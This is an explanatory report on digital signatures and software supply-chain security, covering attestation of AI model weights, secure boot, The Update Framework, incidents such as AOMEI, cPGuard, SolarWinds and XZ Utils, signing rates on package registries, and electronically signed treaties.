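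In *AEX* (2026), a proposed extension for AI services, the provider signs a record that ties each request to its answer, so the customer can detect changes made along the way and prove what the provider sent. Sharif's draft adds the hash of the weights. But a server running the cheap model can still sign the expensive model's hash, because the signature covers whatever the server's software puts in the record.

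Hardware attestation can connect the signature to the model that actually ran:

1. The server's processor starts a program in an isolated area of memory and hashes the program.
2. The program loads the weights and checks their hash.
3. The program creates a key pair and keeps the private key in the isolated area.
4. The processor signs a report containing the program's hash and the new public key. The chip's manufacturer has certified the processor's own signing key.
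5. The customer checks the report, confirms that the program is one that independent reviewers have examined, and uses the public key to check each answer.

Instead of taking the provider's word for which model ran, the customer has to trust the chip maker, the firmware and the reviewers of the program. If the program skips the second step, the report proves nothing about the weights. The graphics processor needs similar protection because it does most of the computation. Physical attacks are a serious weakness because the provider usually controls the building. In October 2025, researchers presented TEE.fail, an attack that extracted signing keys from up-to-date Intel servers with less than $1,000 of equipment.

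Zero-knowledge proofs would remove the need to trust the chip. The zkLLM system in *From Models to Services* handles models of up to 13 billion parameters but needs up to 15 minutes per proof, which is far too slow for a conversation.

Some of the hardware is already in use. Amazon, Intel and NVIDIA sell products with isolated memory and signed reports. Since 2024 Apple has used a related design for its Private Cloud Compute service, mainly to protect users' data. iPhones send requests only to servers that prove they are running software listed in a public log. OpenAI attaches signed C2PA labels to generated images, but the labels identify the tool, not the exact weights.

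Sharif wrote in March 2026 that no production system signed each answer in a way that tied it to a model version and its training data. This is one person's assessment, but the formats are certainly at an early stage. Another individual draft submitted to the IETF defines a signed receipt for a single answer from Amazon's or Intel's isolated hardware. A third IETF submission would have providers announce whether they sign every answer, so that customers would notice a missing signature.

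### Is this more than the developer's word?

A signed training record is still only the developer's word. Heron can sign a false record, and it will pass every check. If only Heron has the data, others may never find out.

A signature still shows who made a claim and when. Suppose a newspaper sues Heron over its training data a year after Heron signed the dataset's hash in March. If Heron has to hand over the dataset, the files must match that hash, so it can't quietly remove the newspaper's articles first. If Heron signs a second record with a different dataset for the same run, the two signatures prove that at least one record is false. Heron could avoid being caught this way only by planning the deception before anyone complained. CoSAI adds that users who discover a false claim can stop trusting the signer's other claims.

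This reply is convincing for claims that evidence could contradict, such as a dataset's hash or the dates of a training run. It is much weaker for claims such as "we screened the data carefully". *A Standard for Claiming Transparency and Falsifiability* (Laurie, Anthonysamy and colleagues at Google, 2026) proposes a common format in which providers declare how outsiders can check their promises. A customer could ask for such a declaration in a contract, including who may inspect the training data in a dispute. The developer has to create the record during training because, as Cesarano and Monperrus point out, nobody can reconstruct it afterwards.

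## How software updates are signed

Most programs change every few weeks, while a model's files may stay the same for years, and computers usually install new versions automatically. The update software therefore has to check that a file is both genuine and the current version.

### From the build server to the running program

Suppose Heron fixes a flaw in its translation program. The fix reaches a customer's laptop in seven steps:

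| Step | Signature |
|---|---|
| A developer changes the source code and a colleague reviews the change | Sometimes made, on the change |
| A build server compiles the code into a program | None |
| A signing service signs the finished program | Made |
| The release system adds the program's version number and hash to a list of current files, and signs the list | Made |
| Heron copies the program and the list to download servers around the world | None |
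| The updater on the laptop downloads both | Checked on the list, then the program's hash against the list |
| Windows installs and starts the program | Sometimes checked again |

These signatures protect the program on the download servers and on its way to the laptop. They don't help if somebody alters the code before the signing service receives it.

Software updates need a signature on the file even when they are sent over an encrypted connection. In August 2026, attackers diverted internet traffic meant for the maker of Virtualizor, a program for managing virtual servers, and delivered a malicious update to a handful of customers. Adlam explains in *Virtualizor BGP Hijack* that the false route also affected certificate validation, so the connection had a valid certificate. Virtualizor's update software did not yet check signatures on the packages.

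### Checks at start-up

Malware that has altered the operating system can switch off any check the operating system performs. Secure boot deals with this by starting from hardware that malware can't change. On a typical phone it works as follows:

1. The processor runs a small program from read-only memory. The manufacturer has permanently stored a hash of its public key in the chip.
2. This program checks the signature on the boot loader, which prepares the operating system, and runs it only if the signature is valid.
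3. The boot loader checks the core of the operating system in the same way.
4. The operating system checks drivers and apps.

An attacker can still get past signature checks by using old, flawed software that the manufacturer signed. In March 2023 the security company ESET described BlackLotus, malware that bypassed Secure Boot on fully updated Windows 11 computers. It included its own copy of a Microsoft boot loader with a known flaw. Microsoft had fixed the flaw in January 2022, but the old version still had a valid signature and was not yet on the list of forbidden programs.

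Many phones prevent a return to older system software with a counter that can only go up. If the counter is at 5, the phone refuses any system software numbered 4 or lower, even if its signature is valid. The phone should raise the counter only after the new version has started properly, because a failed update could otherwise leave it with no system software it can run. Manufacturers tend to increase the number only for serious security fixes, since users can't go back afterwards.

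PCs mostly rely on the list of forbidden programs instead, and space for it is limited. After researchers found a flaw in a common Linux boot loader in 2020, blocking the vulnerable versions took up about 10 of the 32 kilobytes typically available. Linux boot loaders now carry generation numbers, so one short entry can block every older version.

### Why a signature on each package is not enough

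Justin Cappos and colleagues described the problem with old signed files in *A Look in the Mirror* (2008). They studied ten package managers, the programs that install and update software on Linux, and found weaknesses in all of them. Linux distributions rely on mirrors, download servers that outsiders run for them. Under a false identity, the researchers applied to run an official mirror for five distributions, and all five accepted their server.

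Someone who controls a mirror can't forge a package without the signing key, but can choose which genuine packages to hand out. If Heron's version 1.0 has a dangerous flaw and version 1.1 fixes it, the attacker has several options:

- In a replay or rollback attack, the mirror offers version 1.0 as the latest release. The signature is valid, and the attacker then exploits the flaw.
- In a freeze attack, the mirror keeps serving the list from the day before version 1.1 came out. The laptop finds no update and reports that everything is current. The mirror's log also gives the attacker the addresses of computers that still have the flaw.
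- In a mix-and-match attack, the mirror combines files from different releases, such as a new program and an old encryption library. The combination may be insecure or may simply crash, and Heron never tested it.

A distribution needs three protections. A signature on the whole package list prevents mixing, version numbers stop a replay on any computer that has already seen a newer list, and an expiry date limits how long a freeze can last. Debian signed its package list in 2008, but an attacker could replay an entire old list until Debian added expiry dates.

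### The Update Framework

The Update Framework (TUF), which Sigstore uses to distribute its own keys, combines these defences. Cappos developed it with Justin Samuel and two developers of the Tor anonymity network, Nick Mathewson and Roger Dingledine. Their 2010 paper, *Survivable Key Compromise in Software Update Systems*, starts from the assumption that somebody will eventually steal a key. TUF therefore divides the work among four roles. Heron might set them up like this:

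| Role | What the key holders sign | Keys needed | Where the keys are | Expires after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Root | The public keys for all four roles and the number of signatures each needs | 3 of 5 | Offline, with different people | 1 year |
| Targets | The name, size and hash of every file that users may install | 2 of 3 | Offline | 3 months |
| Snapshot | The version number of every current list of files | 1 | On a server | 1 week |
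| Timestamp | The version number and hash of the current snapshot | 1 | On a server | 1 day |

A large project can have many lists, because the holders of the targets keys can delegate part of their authority, for example by letting the Android team approve files in the Android folder. The snapshot is useful because it specifies which versions of these lists belong together.

A laptop with a copy of Heron's root file from the original installation checks for updates as follows:

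1. It looks for a newer root file and checks it.
2. It downloads the timestamp file and checks its signature and expiry date. The version number must not be lower than the last one the laptop saw.
3. If the timestamp file lists a new snapshot, the laptop downloads it. The hash must match the one in the timestamp file, and no list may have a lower version number than before.
4. It downloads the targets list with the version number given in the snapshot, and checks for two valid signatures.
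5. It downloads the program and compares its size and hash with the list. Knowing the size in advance stops a malicious server from sending data until the disk is full.

The timestamp file is tiny, so a laptop can fetch it every hour. If the laptop's clock is right, an attacker without any keys can hide a new release for a day at most, until the last genuine timestamp expires.

### What a thief can do with each key

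A stolen key is useful only to someone who can also get files to the victims, through a mirror, a hijacked connection or Heron's own servers. A thief with that access could do the following:

| Stolen keys | What the thief can do | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Timestamp | Hide new releases | Until the snapshot expires, up to a week |
| Snapshot | Nothing | The timestamp file contains the genuine snapshot's hash |
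| Timestamp and snapshot | Hide releases for longer, or combine lists from different dates on computers that have not seen newer ones | Until the targets list expires, up to three months |
| Two targets keys | Nothing, unless the servers accept the false list | The snapshot gives the genuine list's version number |
| Two targets keys, timestamp and snapshot | Install malware | Until users receive a new root file |
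| Three root keys | Replace every other key and install malware | Until users get a new root file by another route |

The fourth limit is weaker than it looks because the snapshot and timestamp keys usually sign automatically. A thief who has two targets keys and can upload a false list to Heron's server will probably get the other two signatures as well. The offline targets keys are therefore users' main protection from malware. A site such as PyPI, where thousands of volunteers expect new packages to appear within minutes, can't wait for somebody to get a key out of a safe. Under the plan for TUF on PyPI, the keys for new uploads stay on a server despite the greater risk.

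If someone steals the timestamp key, the root holders sign a new root file that lists a replacement. Suppose laptops have version 4 of the root file and Heron publishes version 5. A laptop accepts version 5 only if it is signed with three of the root keys listed in version 4 and three of those listed in version 5. Signatures made with the old keys show that the change is authorised. Requiring the new keys too confirms that their holders have the private keys, so a copying error can't lock Heron out of its own system.

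The same rule lets Heron replace a stolen root key, because a thief with one key can't meet the threshold of three. A laptop that has been offline since version 2 has to fetch versions 3, 4 and 5 in order. It can accept 3 and 4 even if they have expired, because it uses them only to reach the newest version.

A thief with the timestamp key could also sign a file numbered two billion, and laptops that received it would then reject Heron's genuine file number 813. TUF therefore deletes the saved timestamp and snapshot files when a new root file replaces the timestamp or snapshot keys, and the count restarts.

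Uptane adapts TUF to cars, which contain dozens of small computers that control parts such as the brakes and locks. An image repository with offline keys signs a list of every genuine file, while a director repository with online keys signs a list of the files chosen for each car. A computer in the car installs a file only if both lists give the same hash for it. An attacker who takes over the director can't install malware, but can choose a bad combination of genuine files. Some of the car's computers are too slow for the full procedure, so they check only the director's signature and rely on a more powerful computer in the car to do the rest.

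### AOMEI: malware for ten minutes at a time

AOMEI, a company registered in Hong Kong, makes a Windows backup program called Backupper. Between April and July 2026, attackers repeatedly altered files on AOMEI's servers. According to Google's *Investigating Ephemeral Supply Chain Tampering* (2026), each change lasted five to ten minutes before the authentic files returned. Google's investigators had not seen a supply-chain attack with such brief changes before.

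The attackers didn't exploit a bug in Backupper. As Santharam, Praveen Kumar D and Somasundaram (2026), in *AOMEI Backupper supply-chain compromise*, explain, they used the channel that delivers promotional pop-ups:

1. Backupper downloaded a settings file from AOMEI. The file contained the address of an archive and the archive's MD5 hash.
2. The attackers had changed both, so Backupper fetched their archive and found that the hash matched.
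3. Backupper unpacked the archive into a folder meant for web pages and images.
4. A companion program, ABNotify, read a second settings file and opened a page from that folder in a window of one pixel by one pixel. The page started a program called upgrade-now.exe.
5. This program installed Radmin, a genuine remote-control tool, along with a malicious library. The genuine Radmin launcher then loaded the library, which gave the attackers access.

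Backupper and ABNotify were signed, but the two settings files and upgrade-now.exe were not. The only check on the archive used a hash that the attackers had supplied. Backupper fetched everything over encrypted connections, but this didn't help because the attackers had changed the files at the source.

A signature on the settings files would have stopped the attack, provided that Backupper checked it and AOMEI kept the key off the web servers. Requiring each program to have a valid signature, no matter whose, would be much weaker. It would have blocked upgrade-now.exe, but the attackers might have been able to start the genuine Radmin launcher directly, with their library beside it. To prevent that, AOMEI would need to sign a manifest of the whole archive.

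Short windows limit the number of victims. If every copy of Backupper checked once a day at a random time, a ten-minute window would reach about 1 in 144 copies. But short windows also make an attack very hard to investigate. *AOMEI yet to notify customers after hackers hijacked its software updates* (Martin and Greig, 2026) reports that the security company ManageEngine warned AOMEI in June. ManageEngine says AOMEI first blamed someone altering the files in transit. The attackers struck at least twice more, and AOMEI found traces of them only after ManageEngine supplied the exact time of an attack in July. If Backupper had accepted only settings files that appeared in a transparency log, each false file would have left a permanent entry.

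### cPGuard: nearly 3,000 servers in 70 minutes

The attack on cPGuard, a security program for Linux web servers, was much quicker. *cPGuard's Own Update Channel Shipped a Root Backdoor to About 2,950 Servers* (Duggan, 2026) relays a timeline from OPSSHIELD, the company that makes cPGuard. The attacker began probing the company's billing website on 1 November 2026 at 15:38 UTC, and by 22:58 could run commands on the billing and licensing server. Just after 02:04 the next morning, the attacker used a stolen access key to upload a fake update to the company's update storage.

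The first customers' servers installed it at 02:08. Zorz (2026), in *Poisoned cPGuard update hits thousands of web hosting servers*, puts the total at about 2,950 servers in a little over 70 minutes. The update ran with full administrator rights, copied password files, login keys and other secrets, and left a backdoor. (The sample log in OPSSHIELD's *cPGuard security advisory* (2026) has installations spread over ten hours, so administrators should not rely on the 70 minutes when they check their own records.)

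It isn't publicly known whether OPSSHIELD signed its updates. The company attributes the attack to stolen credentials for its distribution system. Since someone with a storage key could get servers to run a new script within minutes, cPGuard probably either didn't check a signature or accepted one that the attacker could obtain from the systems already under attack. The first explanation is simpler, but the known facts don't rule out the second.

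In either case, TUF's offline targets keys would have stopped the update. The attacker could have filled the storage with false files, but cPGuard would have rejected any that weren't on a list signed with keys kept in a safe. A signing key stored next to the access key might not have helped, because the attacker might have taken it too. OPSSHIELD still doesn't know how the attacker got the access key.

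OPSSHIELD detected the attack within 12 hours and released a version that removes the backdoor. The Hacker News' *cPGuard Update Channel Hijacked to Backdoor Linux Servers and Collect Password Hashes* (2026) reports that the attacker had collected at least 32 files of stolen data, each from a different customer's server. Administrators who update still have to change every password and key that the script may have copied.

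### SolarWinds and XZ Utils: valid signatures on malicious code

Better signature checks would not have stopped the attack on SolarWinds, an American company whose Orion program monitors large computer networks. Attackers whom the US government later identified as Russian intelligence got into the company's build system. When the build server started compiling Orion, their malware swapped one source file for a version with a backdoor, then restored the original afterwards. SolarWinds signed the result as usual. Up to 18,000 customers installed it from March 2020, and nobody noticed until December, when the security company FireEye investigated a breach of its own network.

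Attackers still target build systems. In 2026 somebody added a backdoor to paid WordPress plugins made by ShapedPlugin. Security Affairs' *ShapedPlugin Supply Chain Attack Backdoors Pro Plugin Updates* reports that four files changed within two hours on 21 May, which fits a compromised automated build better than manual edits to the packages.

Someone using the name Jia Tan spent about two years contributing helpful changes to XZ Utils, a compression tool found on most Linux systems, and became one of its two maintainers. In February 2024 Jia Tan published version 5.6.0, which contained a backdoor into servers that accept remote logins, and signed it with a genuine maintainer's key. The backdoor also checked signatures, so only the holder of a particular private key could use it. Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, found it after noticing that logins on a test system took half a second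 longer than usual. By then it had reached test versions of Debian and Fedora, but not the stable versions that most servers run.

| Attack | Did the software's maker sign the malicious code? | Did a signature check take place? | What would have stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AOMEI, 2026 | No | No, only a hash check | A signed manifest, with the key kept off the servers |
| cPGuard, 2026 | Probably not | Probably not | A signed list, with offline keys |
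| SolarWinds, 2020 | Yes | A check would have passed | A second build on a separate system |
| XZ Utils, 2024 | Yes, through a maintainer | A check would have passed | A second person examining the release files |

### Reproducible builds and several approvals

Rebuilding a program and comparing hashes works only if the build is reproducible, meaning that the same source code and tools always produce exactly the same file. Compilers often record the time or the folder name, or process files in whatever order the disk supplies them, so for most programs developers first have to set these details to fixed values.

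A second build on a clean computer would have exposed the SolarWinds attack, because the resulting file would have had a different hash. SolarWinds now builds its software in several separate environments and compares the results. Customers benefit more if outsiders rebuild the software. For example, several volunteers build each release of Bitcoin Core, the main Bitcoin program, and sign the resulting hashes.

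Heron could go further and have its updater require matching hashes from two of three independent builders. If each builder has a 5% chance of being compromised in a given year, the chance that at least two are is

3 × 0.05^2 × 0.95 + 0.05^3 = 0.7%.

The benefit is smaller if all three have the same weakness, such as a compiler that adds a backdoor to everything it compiles.

Rebuilding XZ Utils from its release archive would have reproduced the backdoor. The archive contained a script that was not in the public repository, and this script extracted the malicious code from what looked like test data. Comparing the archive with the repository would have revealed the script, but release archives often contain extra generated files, so a difference didn't look suspicious. Projects can avoid this problem by making the archive reproducible from the repository too.

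Requiring several people to approve a release makes it harder for one person, or a thief with one person's password, to publish malware. *Hijacked Developer Account Used to Plant Stealer in OVHcloud CLI* (Kovacs, 2026) describes how a hacker needed only one GitHub account to replace a cloud company's release files with a program that steals secrets. Requiring a second approval would have blocked that attack if users' computers had checked for it. It would have stopped Jia Tan, the attacker who became a maintainer of XZ Utils, only if the other approver had studied the release closely, and the project's only other maintainer was an overworked volunteer.

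### Careful approval and urgent patches

Every extra approval delays updates, including security fixes. The WannaCry malware spread around the world in May 2017 through a flaw that Microsoft had fixed two months earlier. Publishing a fix can temporarily increase the danger, because attackers compare the old and new versions to find the flaw.

Fast updates can do harm even without an attacker. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty file, which crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers in the 78 minutes before the company withdrew it.

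A waiting period before installation gives someone else time to notice a problem. A one-day wait would have protected cPGuard's customers, since OPSSHIELD detected the fake update within 12 hours. It would not have stopped the XZ backdoor, which Freund reported after 34 days, or the SolarWinds one, which lasted about nine months. Waiting also leaves users exposed to every flaw that the update fixes.

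Many companies instead release an update to a small share of users first and watch for trouble. This works well against accidents but may not work against an intruder who controls the update server, who can offer the file to everybody at once. The users' computers therefore have to enforce the delay themselves. Heron's updater could wait a random time of up to a day before installing an ordinary release and skip the wait only for a release marked urgent in the signed list.

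An attacker would then want to mark every release urgent. Heron could require three signatures for urgent releases instead of the usual two, and keep enough key holders on call to provide them within an hour. TUF's delegation can limit the damage if this fails, for example by letting on-call staff sign for only one program, with keys that expire after a month.

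## How often signatures are made and checked

Offline keys and extra approvals protect Heron's customers only if the customers' computers check the signatures. Figures on the use of signatures can refer to four different quantities:

- the share of releases that have a signature
- the share of those signatures that are valid
- the share of users who check them
- the share of users who check that the signature comes from the right developer

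A signature stops an impostor only if someone checks that it belongs to the right developer, but most published figures give the share of releases that are signed, because that is the easiest to measure.

### Four registries up to 2023

Schorlemmer, Kalu and colleagues (2024), in *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries*, counted signatures on PyPI, Maven Central (for Java packages), Docker Hub (for container images, which bundle a program with everything it needs to run) and Hugging Face. The study covers January 2015 to December 2023 and only packages with at least five versions. That left 205,513 packages on PyPI, 91,719 on Docker Hub and 128,338 on Hugging Face. For Maven Central, the researchers checked a random sample of 49,959. The results for 2023 were:

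| Registry | Items published | Signed | Valid, as a share of signed items | Signed and valid, as a share of all items |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| PyPI | 2.75 million files | 0.2% | 48.4% | 0.1% |
| Maven Central | 1.55 million files | 97.1% | 72.9% | 70.8% |
| Docker Hub | 5 million image versions | 1.0% | 100% | 1.0% |
| Hugging Face | 2.02 million changes | 0.1% | 23.9% | 0.01% |

PyPI stopped accepting PGP signatures in May 2023, which lowers its figure for that year. Over all nine years, 1.2% of its files had a signature, and 50.2% of those signatures were valid. Over the same period, Maven Central had a signing rate of 94.1%, and 68.5% of its signatures were valid. The corresponding figures were 2.5% and 100% for Docker Hub, and 0.1% and 20.2% for Hugging Face.

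The validity rates are not strictly comparable. Docker's signing tool doesn't let anyone upload a bad signature, so the researchers counted every signature there as valid. Hugging Face doesn't publish its users' keys, so they relied on the site's "verified" mark and couldn't find out why the other signatures failed. On Maven Central, the most common problem was an expired key. The researchers counted these signatures as failures even if the key was valid on the day of signing, which overstates the problem, but in about one in six of these cases the developer had signed after the key expired. On PyPI, they couldn't find the public key for 23% of the signatures made in 2023, and the owner had revoked the key for another 19%.

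Maven Central has required signatures since 2005, while PyPI never did. Both used PGP, so the difficulty of the tool can't explain why Maven Central's signing rate was 97% and PyPI's was close to zero. PyPI's rate also fell after March 2018, when the site removed the parts of its pages that encouraged signing. The same statistical test found a smaller change on Docker Hub, which had no new policy at the time, so PyPI's decision may not explain the whole fall. News of attacks, including SolarWinds, had no measurable effect on signing rates at any registry.

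Good tools improved the quality of signatures but not their number. Docker's tool produced no failures, yet developers signed only 1% of image versions in 2023. Getting started seems to be the main hurdle. A file on PyPI had a 1.25% chance of being signed, but a 42.6% chance if its package already had a signed file. Part of that difference must come from the developers themselves, since those who sign once probably care more about security.

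### Newer counts and what they count

PyPI replaced PGP signatures with attestations, which link a package to the repository and build script that produced it. Most come from projects that use "trusted publishing", where a build service uploads releases under its own identity instead of using a developer's password or token. PyPI already had more than 20,000 attestations when the feature launched in November 2024 (PyPI, 2024). npm has offered a similar attestation, called provenance, since September 2023.

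Recent figures range from 2% to over 50%, depending on which packages the researchers included:

| Date | Packages or files covered | Share with an attestation |
|---|---|---:|
| 2025 | All uploads to PyPI | 17% |
| April 2026 | Latest versions of the 50 most-downloaded npm packages | 12% |
| May 2026 | Latest versions of all packages on npm, PyPI, crates.io and RubyGems | 2.0% to 6.6%, depending on the registry |
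| September 2026 | Popular npm packages with regular releases | 51% |
| September 2026 | Random npm packages with regular releases | 26% |
| September 2026 | Popular PyPI packages with regular releases | 48% |
| September 2026 | Random PyPI packages with regular releases | 26% |

The 17% comes from PyPI (2025) and counts uploads, so a project that releases every day has far more weight than one that releases once a year. The April figure, from the blog post *I audited the top 50 npm packages* (2026), represents just six packages. *Reproducibility is Not Enough* (Solarin, Kalu and colleagues, 2026) counts each package once, including long-abandoned ones. The September figures come from samples of about 110 to 120 packages each in *A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026). Each of those packages had at least four releases since April 2024 and counted as attested if it had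 at least one attested release. The figures are therefore high for active projects and low for all the packages a user could download.

npm also signs every release with its own key, so in one sense all its packages have a signature, but that one shows only that the file came from npm.

The 2023 figure for Hugging Face is a poor guide to current practice. It counts signed changes to repositories, so it would exclude model signatures that developers upload as separate files, as IBM now does.

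### What practitioners say

Registry data can show how many signatures are made but not whether anyone's computer checks them, so the best evidence on checking comes from interviews. Kalu, Singla and colleagues interviewed 18 security practitioners at 13 organisations for *An Industry Interview Study of Software Signing for Supply Chain Security* (2024), which appeared at the USENIX Security conference in 2025. All 18 said they signed their final products. Fourteen signed the output of their build systems, but only two checked that signature before release. Three checked signatures on other people's components, mostly commercial ones. One participant thought that little would happen if a colleague stopped signing code changes. Another, whose company signs its container images, knew of no customer who verified the signatures.

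Ten people named key management as an obstacle, more than named any other. Six mentioned poor compatibility with other systems, and six mentioned a lack of signature checking. Five said that engineers lacked the expertise, and four found the tools hard to use.

Sigstore is meant to remove the work of managing keys. *Why Johnny Adopts Identity-Based Software Signing* (Kalu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a paper for the same conference in 2026, reports on 17 practitioners, 13 of whom worked at organisations that use Sigstore. Eight praised its ease of use. Six had trouble with the public log, either because it could reveal confidential information or because they needed to check signatures offline. Six complained about the documentation, and four about limits on how many signatures the free service would make. The participants hardly mentioned monitoring the log for false entries. The four whose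 organisations didn't use Sigstore mostly gave organisational reasons, such as a policy against outside code.

The two papers almost certainly analyse the same round of interviews, with one person left out of the second paper, so they do not amount to 35 independent interviews. The participants' jobs and years of experience match almost exactly, and both papers report 506 coded notes and 89% agreement between coders. The researchers recruited through personal contacts, starting with organisers of a 2023 cloud-computing conference, and didn't include volunteers who maintain packages in their spare time. A follow-up survey on Sigstore produced only seven usable responses in five months.

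These limits make the percentages unreliable, but the sample probably overstates how much signatures are used, since the participants were security specialists and several had worked on signing tools. If few of them check signatures on the components they use, ordinary developers are unlikely to check more often.

### Checking for the right signer

Users can't realistically check every package by hand. npm's *Viewing package provenance* tells them to look for a green check mark on a package's page and click it for details. Cesarano and Monperrus found that a typical set of 48 open-source AI projects depends on 11,508 packages. At one minute per package, checking them all would take 192 hours, and users would have to check again after each update.

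A program can do this much faster, but it needs an expected signer to compare against. With trust on first use, it would raise an alarm whenever the signer changes. But a keyless certificate also names the branch or tag (a label for one version of the code), so a project that builds each release from a new tag gets a slightly different identity every time. Santos-Grueiro tested this rule on 165 packages with at least two keyless signatures, and it raised an alarm for 125. Ignoring the branch and tag reduced this to 23, but such a check would also accept a release from an unexpected branch.

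A project can also record the expected publisher in its lock file, which lists the exact package versions it uses. *Why pylock.toml includes digital attestations*, on snarky.ca, argues that Python's new lock-file format would have alerted users to malicious releases that an attacker uploaded directly to PyPI, if the affected project had already been using attestations.

pnpm, a program for installing npm packages, has offered a simpler automatic check since November 2025. If an earlier release of a package had provenance, pnpm refuses a later one without it. The check is off by default, but Santos-Grueiro found 4,516 public repositories that had turned it on. It blocked the latest versions of 16 of the 1,000 most popular packages. One release caused 14 of these failures, and it was a genuine security fix for an old version of the package semver, which a maintainer had published by hand. Of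 the repositories that use the check, 37% make exceptions for particular releases or packages.

Santos-Grueiro also applied the rule to 41 malicious releases from 12 past attacks that used stolen credentials. It would have flagged 17 of the releases. However, the attackers could have got 15 of those 17 past the check by adding evidence of their own. In most cases this would have been provenance from a repository they controlled, which would have worked because pnpm checks whether a release has provenance but not whose it is.

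### Does signing pay if nobody checks?

Signatures may be rarely used because they bring little benefit when nobody checks them, in which case developers are right not to bother. Another explanation is that signatures could be valuable, but only once software checks them automatically. Registries' changes to their rules and defaults provide some evidence on both explanations.

Maven Central's rule fits the first explanation. The rule led developers to sign nearly every file, but more than a quarter of the signatures from 2023 failed verification. If most users' software had rejected files whose signing keys were missing or expired, developers would probably have noticed and fixed the problem.

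PyPI's experience since 2024 is harder to reconcile with either view. Sigstore explains that projects using trusted publishing and the standard GitHub upload script produce attestations by default. Trail of Bits' *Attestations* (2024), from the company that helped build the feature, said these projects probably wouldn't have to change anything. The share of uploads with an attestation reached 17% in 2025, whereas PGP signatures had averaged 1.2%. So signing spread without depending on users to check signatures, because it had become almost no extra work for developers. But the default affects only projects that choose trusted publishing, which accounted for just over 20% of uploads.

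Attestations can also be useful when few people check them. In December 2024, attackers published two malicious versions of Ultralytics, a popular image-recognition package, through the project's own build script. They then uploaded two more with a token that nobody had revoked. The second pair had no attestations, which helped investigators tell the two routes apart. deps.dev's *Introducing PyPI digital attestation support* cites the incident as a case where the work on attestations proved useful. However, this helped only after the attack and did not protect people who had already installed the package.

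The pnpm results suggest that automatic checking also depends on signing. In seven of the 12 attacks, the package had no earlier evidence to compare with, so the check could not have helped. Santos-Grueiro found the same problem in a wider set of 1,654 attacked packages, where only 17.5% had such evidence. Waiting one day before installing any new release would have kept out 36 of the 41 malicious releases without using signatures.

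Signed packages are easier to verify than others, but mostly not because of the signature. Solarin and colleagues tried to rebuild 34,005 packages from public information and compare the results with the published files. Even without using the attestations, they could verify a share of attested packages that was 16 to 40 percentage points higher than for other packages, depending on the registry. Using the attestations added at most 3.6 points. Careful projects are more likely to sign, so requiring signatures would not make the other projects as careful.

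A more promising approach is for the registry to check each release once, at upload, for all its users. npm and crates.io already let a project refuse any upload made with a token. In the 12 attacks Santos-Grueiro studied, this setting would have stopped all 20 releases published with only a stolen token but none of the 21 published from hijacked accounts, because someone who controls the account can change the setting. npm is moving in this direction after Shai-Hulud, a worm that spread through its packages in 2025. Its owner, GitHub, plans to abolish the oldest type of token and speed up adoption of trusted publishing, according to RedMonk.

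If the installing program relied on the registry's check, users would depend on the registry's honesty and security. *Why Software Signing (Still) Matters* (2025) argues that the point of a signature is to let people check software without relying on the reputation of whoever delivers it. To serve that purpose, the installing program has to repeat the check itself.

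## Signing treaties and other agreements between states

A package registry can reject an unsigned upload automatically. With treaties, officials and sometimes judges decide whether a document is genuine, and they follow rules much older than digital signatures. If a dispute breaks out years after a signing, they may have to answer three separate questions:

- Is this the text that the states agreed on?
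- Did this official sign it?
- Did the signature bind the state?

A digital signature is strong evidence on the first question and useful evidence on the second. It hardly helps with the third.

### How states settle these questions on paper

Most of the rules are in the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. Courts apply many of them as customary law, so they also matter to countries that never ratified the convention, such as the United States and Iran.

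Under Article 10, negotiators "authenticate" the text, or fix it as final. They can agree on any method, and if they don't agree on one, they sign or initial the document. In an agreement between two states, each usually keeps a signed original. A treaty among many states usually has a single original, which a depositary keeps. The depositary, often the UN Secretary-General, sends certified copies to the parties.

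UN members must also register their treaties with the UN, and a state cannot rely on an unregistered treaty before a UN body. The United Nations' *Review of the regulations to give effect to Article 102* (2020) counts more than 73,000 treaties registered since 1945, though states have failed to submit a significant number of others. Since February 2019, a state has been able to send just an electronic copy, with an official's statement that it is true and complete. About 80% of submissions in the first 16 months were electronic, usually sent by email or on a CD-ROM or USB stick.

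Under Article 7, a head of state, head of government or foreign minister can sign without proof of authority. Anyone else generally needs "full powers", a document from one of those three. The United Nations (2026) explained in an April letter to governments that full powers must identify the treaty and the person who may sign it, and must include a date, a place and a signature. Under older United Nations guidance, an official seal is optional and can't replace the signature. A signature made without authority has no legal effect unless the state later confirms it.

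Even an authorised signature may not bind the state. The United Nations' *Treaty Handbook* distinguishes a "definitive" signature, which binds the state, from a "simple" one, which binds it only after ratification or a similar step. Some signed documents are not treaties, and a document's title does not determine whether it is one. In 1994 the International Court of Justice ruled that the minutes of a meeting between the foreign ministers of Qatar and Bahrain were a binding agreement, although Bahrain's minister said he had never intended to make one. Nobody disputed the signatures, so better proof of who signed would not have resolved the case.

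### Four agreements with electronic signatures

| Agreement | Did the signatories use cryptography? | Whose certificates did they use? | Was it a treaty? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US–Ireland communiqué, 1998 | Yes | A Dublin company's | Disputed |
| Estonia–Finland memorandum, 2013 | Yes | Those on the two countries' ID cards | No |
| European Commission–World Bank agreement, 2020 | Yes, at least the Commission | The Commission's own signing service; the World Bank's are unknown | Not under the 1969 convention, which covers only states |
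| US–Iran memorandum, 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Disputed |

In September 1998, President Bill Clinton and the Irish prime minister, Bertie Ahern, signed a communiqué on electronic commerce at a computer factory in Dublin. Bakyov (2025), in *International Treaties Concluded Through Digital Means*, describes how each leader put a smart card with a 1,024-bit key into a reader and typed a code. Clinton's certificate stated that he was the president. The supplier, Baltimore Technologies, thought the signing would be over too quickly for an audience, so it made an animation of the signatures moving from the cards to the document. Bakyov could not find the communiqué's text online, and press reports disagree about whether the communiqué was binding.

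Estonia and Finland later claimed to have made the first digitally signed international agreement. Nextgov's *Behold* reports that their prime ministers used ID cards to sign a memorandum on electronic services on 10 December 2013, each at his own desk. Siim Sikkut, an Estonian government adviser, said the 1998 signatures had "only ceremonial value" because the cards were made for one event, while the new memorandum contained clear commitments.

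This claim to be first is weak. In June 1998, three months before the Dublin ceremony, ministers from Canada and Singapore and the governor of Pennsylvania digitally signed a memorandum on technology in education. And, as Bakyov notes, the Estonian–Finnish memorandum creates no legal obligations and rules out registration with the UN. Its novelty was that the leaders signed with the same kind of card as ordinary citizens. Estonia's software already accepted Finnish cards, so neither side needed a new system to check the other's signature.

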